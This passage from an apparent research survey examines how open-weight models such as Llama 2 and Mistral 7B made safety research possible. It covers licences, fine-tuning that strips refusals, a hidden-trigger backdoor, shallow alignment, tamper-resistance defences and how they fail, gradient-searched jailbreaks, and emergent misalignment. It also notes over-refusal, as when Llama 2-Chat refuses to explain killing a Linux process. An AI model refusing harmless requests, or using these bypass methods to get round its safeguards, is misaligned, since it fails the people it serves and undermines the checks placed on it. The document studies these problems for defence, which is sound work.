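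Researchers could therefore inspect the finished assistant but not the process that had produced it. Suppose a researcher wants to know why Llama 2-Chat refuses to discuss killing a character in a game. The annotators may have preferred such refusals, which one could check by reading their comparisons. Or the annotators may have chosen sensibly, but the safety reward model may have learned to penalise the word "kill", which one could check by having it score harmless sentences containing the word. Or context distillation may have made the model too cautious, which a comparison of checkpoints from before and after that step might reveal. With only Meta's release, the researcher could describe the refusal in detail but could not tell which explanation was right.

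The comparisons might have been especially useful here because Meta filtered them. It left out every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, assuming that people would find safer responses better. This may have made the model more cautious than its annotators, but nobody outside Meta can test this without the data.

Some of the smaller projects were more open in this respect. Beeching and colleagues published StackLLaMA's reward model and the full training code, and anyone could download the preference data used to train StableVicuna. But public reward models were a poor substitute for Meta's. When Touvron and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's reward model, it agreed with annotators on 68.4% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons but did little better than guessing on Meta's safety comparisons, at 53.4%.

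### The same model with and without safety training

Meta did release both the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They have the same design, number of weights and pre-training, so any difference between them comes from what Meta did afterwards. In Touvron and colleagues' own tests of toxic language, 24.6% of the 70-billion-parameter base model's responses were toxic, compared with 0.01% of the chat model's. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50.2% for the base model to 64.1% for the chat model.

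A researcher with both the base and chat weights can study how safety training changed the model internally. For example, they could give both models the same harmful and harmless requests and train a probe on each model's activations to tell the requests apart. If the probes work equally well, the base model could already distinguish harmful requests, and safety training probably taught it to act on the distinction. If only the chat model's probe works, the training may have created the distinction. An API that offered only the chat model could not support this experiment, even if it returned activations. The experiment would fit on a single consumer graphics card, since the two 7-billion-parameter models can run one after the other.

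LLaMA and Vicuna already formed a similar pair of base and fine-tuned models, but comparing them shows what a model learns from copying ChatGPT's answers. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 2-Chat shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and context distillation. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to start from the base model and repeat the steps one at a time, with other data and a new reward model.

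## What did Mistral 7B and its licence add?

Two months after Llama 2, the newly founded company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test Mistral AI reported. Its licence put almost no conditions on the weights. University researchers got a much better base model for the same hardware, but Llama 2-Chat remained the better subject for studying refusals because Mistral AI described no safety training like Meta's.

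### A stronger model for one graphics card

Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), published on 27 September, announced a base model with 7.3 billion parameters and a version fine-tuned for chat. A paper with the same title, by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), followed in October and reported twelve test results.

| Test | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
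| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.0% | 34.3% | 52.2% |
| MBPP (short computer programs) | 26.1% | 35.4% | 47.5% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 69.6% | 69.9% |

Mistral 7B was far ahead in mathematics and programming but only just ahead on TriviaQA. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it matched a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning tests, but only one 1.9 times its size on knowledge tests. They suggest that a smaller model can store fewer facts.

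Mistral AI ran all the tests itself, on Meta's models as well as its own. This is fairer than comparing scores from papers that used different settings, though the company still chose the settings. It also kept its training data private, so outsiders could not check whether the data included any of the test questions.

Mistral 7B scored 60.1% on MMLU and takes 14.6 GB of memory. Of the models Meta had released, only the largest LLaMA and the largest Llama 2 had passed 60%, and they take 130 GB and 140 GB. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) traces how the smallest model to pass 60% shrank from DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, to Chinchilla, with 70 billion, and then to the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Universities could not download any of those three.

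Even the comparison with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 mattered to a laboratory with one consumer card, because that model takes 26 GB, slightly more than a 24 GB card can hold. Mistral 7B fits on the same card and leaves over 9 GB free for activations. Storing the larger model's weights at 4 bits would have made it fit, but rounding the weights changes the activations a little, which is awkward for a laboratory studying them. Full fine-tuning with Adam takes at least 117 GB for Mistral 7B and 208 GB for the larger model, so two 80 GB cards might be enough instead of three.

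Mistral 7B also needs less memory to process long texts. As a model generates text, each attention head normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each list contains 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that would take 0.52 MB per token, or 4.3 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. Mistral AI made each group of four heads share one key and one value, which cuts the total to about 1.1 GB, and limited each layer to the last 4,096 tokens, which halves it again. Information from earlier tokens can still reach the end of the text, because each layer can carry it forward by another 4,096 tokens.

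### What the company said about safety

Mistral AI presented the chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, as a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to fine-tune. The company trained it using only public instruction datasets from Hugging Face. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, Instruct scored 6.84, compared with 6.65 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. On a website that showed the two models' answers side by side without naming the models, visitors preferred Mistral's 5,020 times and Llama 2's 4,143 times.

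Mistral AI warned in the announcement that Instruct had no moderation mechanism, and said it hoped to work with the community on adding guardrails. This fits the rationale in its statement on open models the same day, that developers with the weights can set the guardrails and tone they want instead of accepting the choices of a company behind an API. The company also argued that open models would let public institutions audit AI systems and detect misuse. It did not discuss people who would use the freedom developers gain from the weights to run models without guardrails.

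In October, Jiang and colleagues at Mistral proposed a system prompt that tells the model to be useful but avoid harmful content. They reported that with this prompt Mistral 7B Instruct declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test. The prompt lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.58, while Meta's system prompt for Llama 2 lowered it to 6.38. When asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), Instruct explained the command, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, using Meta's prompt, refused.

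The perfect score is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues don't explain where the 175 requests came from, or how many the model declined without the system prompt. In XSTest, where it had no system prompt, Instruct complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested. Anyone running the model can also delete the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B Instruct to classify requests and answers as acceptable or harmful. On a dataset they had compiled, 99.4% of the items the model passed as acceptable were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of all the acceptable items. The model could apparently recognise most harmful requests when asked, although Mistral AI had made no special effort to train it to refuse them.

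That made Mistral 7B a reasonable starting point for researchers who wanted to add safety training and measure its effect. But they could not use Instruct to study what a company's safety training had done. They also couldn't be sure where its occasional refusals came from, because Jiang and colleagues did not name the public datasets used to fine-tune it, some of which may have contained refusals written by ChatGPT.

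### What the licences allowed

Mistral AI released both versions under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that Pythia, MPT-7B and OpenLLaMA already used. Mistral 7B was new in combining those terms with such strong performance for a small model. The other models in the table came with licences written for them: Meta's *OPT-175B LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2022), the BLOOM licence from BigScience (2022), Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* and Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

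| Model | Who could obtain the weights | Could users share modified versions? | Could outputs train other models? | Barred uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Anyone, up to 66 billion parameters; researchers on request for the largest | For noncommercial research, but without sublicensing | For noncommercial research | Commercial, military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses |
| BLOOM | Anyone | Yes, with the same restrictions on use | Yes, but a model trained to imitate BLOOM inherits the restrictions | Thirteen, including medical advice and text not disclosed as machine-written |
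| Pythia | Anyone | Yes, under terms of their choice | Yes | None |
| LLaMA | Researchers whom Meta approved, until the leak | As for OPT | As for OPT | As for OPT |
| Llama 2 | Anyone who gave contact details and accepted the terms, except companies with over 700 million monthly users | Yes, with a copy of the licence | Only Llama 2 and models derived from it | A long list, including crime, weapons, military uses, malware and disinformation |
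| Mistral 7B | Anyone | Yes, under terms of their choice | Yes | None |

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) scored model licences out of 5. Apache 2.0 got 5, BLOOM's licence 4, Llama 2's 3 and OPT's 1. But only one of the five points was for permission to do research, and every licence scored in the paper received it. A university group that ran experiments on its own machines and published only a paper had little reason to care about the other four points.

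Licence terms mattered more to groups that wanted to share a model. Stanford and LMSYS published only the difference between their weights and LLaMA's, which was a cautious reading of an unclear licence. LLaMA's licence allows researchers to distribute copies for noncommercial research and specifies the notice that must go with them. But it is also personal and forbids sublicensing, so anyone who received a copy would probably have needed Meta's permission too. Llama 2's licence removed this difficulty two months before Mistral 7B was released.

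Llama 2's licence introduced a different restriction, which bars users from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta seemed to want some control over who used the model and for what. The clause could affect ordinary alignment research. Suppose a group has Llama 2-Chat judge which of two Pythia answers is less harmful, then trains Pythia to prefer that kind of answer. If making a model safer counts as improving it, the group has broken the licence. Mistral 7B's licence has no such clause, so the group could use that model as the judge instead.

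Meta later relaxed its restriction on training with Llama outputs. Llama 3 still had the restriction, according to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), but Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* allows such training if the name of any model released as a result begins with "Llama". Mistral AI, by contrast, released some of its models under stricter licences. The same 2026 work used a later Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, whose licence generally rules out commercial use without a separate agreement.

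Read literally, Llama 2's list of barred uses also covers some safety research. For example, it forbids using the model to generate malicious code and makes no exception for testing whether the model will comply. Meta almost certainly didn't mean to ban such tests, since the same policy gives an address for reporting risky content that the model produces. The first LLaMA licence had a more awkward clause, which forbade users to get around usage restrictions or enable anything that Meta had disabled. This mattered little for a base model that had no refusals to remove. Meta left the clause out of Llama 2's licence. Had it stayed, it might have covered any study that undid the chat model's safety training.

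The licences also differ in how long a researcher can rely on them. Meta could end anyone's right to use OPT or LLaMA at any time by giving notice, but could end a Llama 2 user's rights only if the user broke the terms or sued over intellectual property. BigScience made its grant irrevocable but asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of BLOOM, even though scientists may need an old version to repeat an experiment. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable and lets users keep any version.

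### Did any licence term stop a research project?

There seems to be no documented case of any of these five licences stopping a research project. Their clearest effect was on Alpaca and Vicuna, whose developers changed how they published their weights but still did the research.

The closest thing to a complaint from a scientist concerns BLOOM. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where the BigScience member yjernite invited comments, a researcher who studies how to hide secret messages in machine-written text objected to the rule that users must disclose such text as machine-generated. Labelling the text would make the hidden messages useless against censors, and the researcher feared for the whole field if other licences copied the rule. The researcher was warning about the future, though, and did not report giving up any work. BigScience promised to discuss the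 objection. For a later version of the licence, it advises people whose harmless use is barred to contact whoever licensed the model.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, came with code and summary results but no weights. It includes a reminder that each family has its own terms for sharing modified models. Those terms may have influenced the decision not to release weights, or the researchers may have seen no need to share them.

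With the largest OPT model, hardware was a more obvious obstacle than the licence. *GPT-Free* reports that Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI said he would love to use the model but that few research laboratories could run it.

This lack of cases is only weak evidence that the terms did no harm. A group that switches models on a university lawyer's advice has little reason to write about it, and a project that never starts produces no paper. Some researchers may also have ignored the terms, especially as it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Some later terms exclude people more directly. Meta does not license its newer multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals living in the European Union, although they may use products that contain them.

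On this evidence, Mistral 7B's quality for its size helped university research more than its licence did. The licence mainly helped groups that wanted to train other models on Mistral 7B's outputs, or to release an assistant without passing on Meta's restrictions, as Hugging Face did with Zephyr in October 2023.

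## What did fine-tuning do to safety training?

Anyone who downloads a chat model can train it further. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, a mostly academic group, published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which found that a small amount of further training removed most of the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, and that even ordinary training data weakened them. They found the same in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could only reach through an API. The discovery therefore didn't require access to the weights, though most later work on explaining and preventing the effect did.

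### Measuring the damage

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 compared each response with the usage policy and scored it from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of responses that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2-Chat (7 billion), before | Llama 2-Chat (7 billion), after |
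|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the group used both before and after training.

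The harmful dataset had at most 100 examples, whereas Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. The cheapest successful run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Larger models were no safer. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to cut the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to about 1%, without reducing its general ability on two tests.

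Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals less, but this result is more surprising. A company that fine-tunes a chat model to tutor schoolchildren does not want to remove its refusals, and may not think to check them afterwards. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training on new data may overwrite what the network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness may also conflict with harmlessness, since a dataset in which the assistant always does what the user asks may teach it to comply with harmful requests too.

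Fine-tuning on ordinary data did the most damage to safety in the same few categories each time, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. The researchers suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, or that the cause lies in the pre-training text, but they did not test which explanation is right.

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data only partly restored the model's safety. Adding 100 refusals to the harmful data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With Alpaca, adding 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. More refusals might be expected to help more if the model had merely forgotten its safety training, but imitating refusals is different from the RLHF that OpenAI originally used.

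Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure whether a response breaks a usage policy, not whether it would help anyone do serious harm.

### The same result through an API

The group tried three of the table's datasets on both models, and OpenAI's model ended with a higher rate than Meta's on each, although OpenAI controlled every training setting except the number of passes through the data. OpenAI also screened the uploaded data but flagged none of the harmful examples.

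A better filter was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score when the group asked it to judge them. But GPT-4 and the other tools they tried missed a second dataset that contained nothing openly harmful, and training on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. Testing the model after training can also miss unsafe behavior. The group fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied with only 4.2% of the harmful instructions in a normal test, but with 63.3% when they contained a hidden trigger.

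The main finding therefore fails the first condition for dependence on the 2023 releases, because an API was enough to produce it. Llama 2-Chat still made the study more useful to other researchers. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and warned that the company might add protections that would stop others from reproducing the work. Nobody can add protections to a copy of Llama 2-Chat that a university has already downloaded. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, so the experiments on OpenAI's models will soon be impossible to repeat.

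Researchers who fine-tuned a model through the API could not see what had changed inside it, so they could not tell from its outputs whether it had lost its safety training or still had it but no longer acted on it.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and of Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. They gave both versions the same harmful requests and answers, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer.

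Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × log(p / q),

where p is the chat model's probability for a token, q is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible next token. If both models give the same probabilities, D is zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9. Then D is about 1.76.

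The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had mostly changed how the models begin their answers. Llama 2-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the 330 harmful instructions. Such openings reduced harmful answers even without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its answer with a refusal. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that a text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to give the advice.

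Such training can look successful even if it changes only how answers begin. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. If training cuts the first from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it is as likely as before to complete the answer. In the experiments, once an answer had begun without a refusal, Llama 2-Chat produced harmful content about half the time.

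Qi and colleagues think that the usual training methods encourage this. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not write ones that begin by helping with a burglary and then refuse halfway through. RLHF scores the model on its own responses. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one.

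The finding also explains why fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on harmful examples, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were largest for the first few tokens. Six weight updates raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

This study depended on the 2023 releases much more than the original discovery did. A company could have supplied the token probabilities through an API that offered both the base and chat versions and returned the probability of every token, but computing the gradients required the weights. The study also needed a chat model with serious safety training and a matching base model. The researchers say they chose Llama 2 and Gemma because those models' safety training was closest to that of the leading closed models. Gemma was not released until 2024. Both models have about 7 billion parameters,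 small enough for a university to fine-tune.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations increasingly distinguish harmful from harmless text as a response gets longer. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the activations there. So the model may continue a harmful answer even though its activations still distinguish it from harmless text. Safety training could then have a shallow effect on the output but a deeper one on what the model represents.

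### Protecting the opening

If the first few tokens matter so much, a developer can extend safety training to later tokens or protect the first few from later changes. Qi and colleagues tried both on Llama 2-Chat.

To extend the training, they fine-tuned the model on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, along with harmless instructions to preserve its other abilities. The model then continued a harmful opening in only 3% to 5% of cases, down from 42% to 57%, and its answers to ordinary requests were nearly as good as before. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals. The researchers also had to add the examples to a finished model, because Meta had not published its training process. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that works during preference training and suppresses unsafe tokens over a whole response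 about three times as strongly as the standard baseline.

To protect the opening, the researchers changed the fine-tuning algorithm. It multiplies the gradient for each token by

w = 2σ(βΔ),

where σ is the same function as in Llama 2's reward model, and Δ is the logarithm of the token's original probability minus the logarithm of its new one. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training then doubles a token's probability. With β at 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.4, and the token has less influence on further training. With β at 0.1, which they used from the sixth token on, w is still 0.97.

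The table shows the share of harmful responses from Llama 2-Chat after each kind of fine-tuning, and its score on the task it was learning.

| Training data | Harmful responses, normal fine-tuning | Harmful responses, protected fine-tuning | Task score, normal | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
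| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The method works well, with some loss of mathematical ability, but only if the person doing the fine-tuning agrees to use it. Anyone who has the weights can use the normal algorithm instead. The researchers therefore recommend it to companies that offer fine-tuning through an API, so this academic work on open-weight models produced a defence that mainly protects closed ones.

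### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to work on computers that the model's developer does not control. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build one by simulating attacks during training. Their method, TAR, repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, measures how much dangerous knowledge comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. A second part of the objective keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to their original values.

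The results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a failed attack. When they trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Making the model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and this defense eventually held up for the whole simulated attack.

They tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with multiple-choice questions on three subjects. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, but not the dangerous details themselves. Guessing would score 25%. The post-attack figures are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

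| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack | General knowledge, no safeguard | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept far more of the knowledge hidden than earlier methods, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points. It did little to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the protected model still succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model.

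Even the stronger results did not hold up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which had been applied to Llama 2-Chat. They reran the original attacks with the original code and found that changing only the random seed could make both defences fail. For RepNoise, the worst of five runs was sometimes almost as harmful as the same attack on an unprotected Llama 2-Chat. The worst run matters more than the average because an attacker can try five times and keep the best result. Small changes to the training software or the wording of the test also produced very different results.

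TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the revised paper, which cites the critique, they claim hundreds. Qi and colleagues still credit both defences as early progress, but suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

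Safety training can also be bypassed without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone who runs a model on their own machine may not need to change its weights, since manipulating its prompts or activations takes far fewer resources. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models defended against harmful fine-tuning with well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences were designed to stop models from learning harmful behaviour, but the models already had much of the relevant knowledge from pre-training.

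This work would have been very difficult without open weights, because an outsider cannot build a safeguard into GPT-3.5 Turbo or test whether one survives unlimited changes to the weights. The 2023 models mattered most at the beginning. RepNoise used Llama 2-Chat, and another defence that Tamirisa and colleagues tested used Zephyr, which Hugging Face had built on Mistral 7B. TAR later used Llama 3.

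### Leaving knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models on the rest, so that the models would not learn information they could later reveal. The group, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gave its models the same design as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

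Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a language model would take a lot of computing, so the researchers began with a list of keywords. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these keywords to need further checking. In one version, the researchers removed the rest. In another, they used a small classifier to review some of the rest and keep the harmless ones, so that the model could still learn ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

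The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, while earlier safeguards tended to fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

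Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard test of that knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added false information about biology to the training data, but this did not help and sometimes raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering also works better against dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as facts about viruses. A model that has learned to write ordinary letters can probably write a fraudulent one without any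 specialised facts.

*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost about $200, so resistance to that many steps is less expensive to overcome than it sounds. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes as models get larger.

*Deep Ignorance* used Pythia's design but not its weights, since the researchers trained every model from scratch. Few universities could do the same, as the filtering alone took 80 data-centre GPUs about a day and a half. The researchers released their models, so others can study the effect of leaving out one part of the training data without paying for the training.

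### Effects beyond the training data

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the new data never mentions. Jan Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They saw it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through the API, and in open-weight models newer than the 2023 releases.

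This misalignment resembles the damage that fine-tuning on Alpaca did to refusals in 2023, since in both cases narrow or ordinary training had a wider effect than anyone intended. But a model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers only to harmful requests, while a misaligned one may give harmful advice to someone who didn't ask for it. Researchers could find both effects through an API, but they need the model's activations to find out whether the many kinds of bad answer have a common cause inside it.

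### Should developers release weights?

These results gave critics of open releases a simple argument. Meta had presented safety training as one of its main precautions for Llama 2-Chat, and others could remove it for a few hundred dollars at most. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that Meta's paper describes the safety training in detail but does not discuss the possibility of removing it by fine-tuning. They acknowledged that public weights enable some kinds of research but warned, like the senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA, that a developer cannot take weights back. They urged developers to test what a model can do after fine-tuning before deciding whether to release it.

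Defenders of open models could answer that the closed model had failed the same test. Qi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and that lawmakers should consider this before treating the two differently. However, when OpenAI withdraws its fine-tuning service, this risk from its models will mostly disappear, while every copy of Llama 2-Chat will remain as easy to change as it was in 2023.

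A stronger defence of open release came in 2024, when Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or existing tools such as search engines. By this standard, a model that gives instructions found in any library adds little risk, even if its refusals are easy to remove. The tests of 2023 cannot show how much risk a model adds, because a response could get the highest harmfulness score without telling the user anything new. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar point about its own models' main weakness, arguing that a model may not add much if a person has to find the dangerous passage first.

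The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar position in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act on them, but not restrict the release of weights for now.

Marginal risk can rise as models improve, though. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues accepted that the danger from current models was limited and based their warning on future ones. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that by 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. They also wrote that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If both judgements were right, open-weight models would have reached that level by the middle of 2026. A 2024 conclusion about marginal risk can't simply be applied to them.

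The law is also unclear about who would be responsible for the harm. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer who releases a model with easily removed safeguards might be failing to take reasonable care, and so could be liable. Qi and colleagues thought in 2023 that the developer might not be responsible, because someone else had removed the safeguards.

If anyone can cheaply remove an open model's refusals, its risk depends on what it can do without them. Estimating marginal risk also requires measuring this, so the two sides could at least agree on what to measure. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards. It argues that the software was needed because the leading open-weight developers had published nothing to suggest they were running such tests thoroughly. Meta, for example, generally did not publish figures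 for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

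## Did attack and defence research need open weights?

Fine-tuning can remove a chat model's refusals, but it requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, and most users can only send prompts. Researchers have therefore also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Anyone with chat access can look for jailbreaks, but weights matter more for estimating how badly a model can fail and for building defences into it.

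### Searching for the worst case

An attacker can choose the one prompt in a million that works, so a model's worst response matters more than its average one. A search for that prompt can only show that the model's worst response is at least as bad as the worst one found. Gradients make the search more thorough because they indicate which changes to a prompt are likely to reduce the chance of a refusal. They also help test defences, since a defence that stops every prompt a person thought of may still fail against a search guided by gradients.

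This kind of search is older than open chat models. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short strings of nonsense that made GPT-2 and other models misbehave. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated the experiment on a small text classifier and found that such a string cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. About half of one set of strings that made GPT-2 produce toxic text also did so on a closed model behind OpenAI's API.

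But GPT-2 was not trained to refuse harmful requests, so these studies could not test safety training. Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat did refuse such requests, and researchers could compute gradients through both models.

### Did the attacks carry over to closed models?

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that prompts found on Vicuna also worked on closed models. The success rates were 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

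The paper's own results table gives success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but it counts a request as a success if any of several prompts worked. Some of those prompts also drew on Guanaco, another assistant built on LLaMA. The better of two prompts found on Vicuna alone worked on about 34% of requests for each OpenAI model. That is still far above the rates without an attack, which were 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4. For PaLM-2, the researchers generated eight answers at a time and needed only one to comply.

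Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In research on image classifiers, attacks transfer much better between a model and another trained on its outputs than between unrelated models. This can't be the whole explanation, since the prompts also worked on PaLM-2 and an early Claude model, and Vicuna wasn't trained on the outputs of either.

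Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the prompts it found on 13 open models. They measured how much each attack raised the share of harmful responses, and the average rise for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat was zero. Prompts found on that model did not reliably transfer to the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

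That pattern fits the imitation theory, though it is weak evidence about the closed models. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publishing, so OpenAI may have changed its models in the meantime. Meade and colleagues say little about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this reason, and because outsiders don't know what filters and system prompts are used with them.

Open models let researchers properly investigate imitation, where one model is trained on another's answers. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on answers written by Llama 2-Chat, much as LMSYS had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's. The copy looked almost as safe as the original: it responded harmfully to 0.2% of ordinary unsafe requests, while Llama 2-Chat did so to none. Under attack, the copy produced harmful responses within the first few steps of the search, while Llama 2-Chat was much harder to break. A model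 can apparently learn how to word a refusal without learning to keep refusing under attack.

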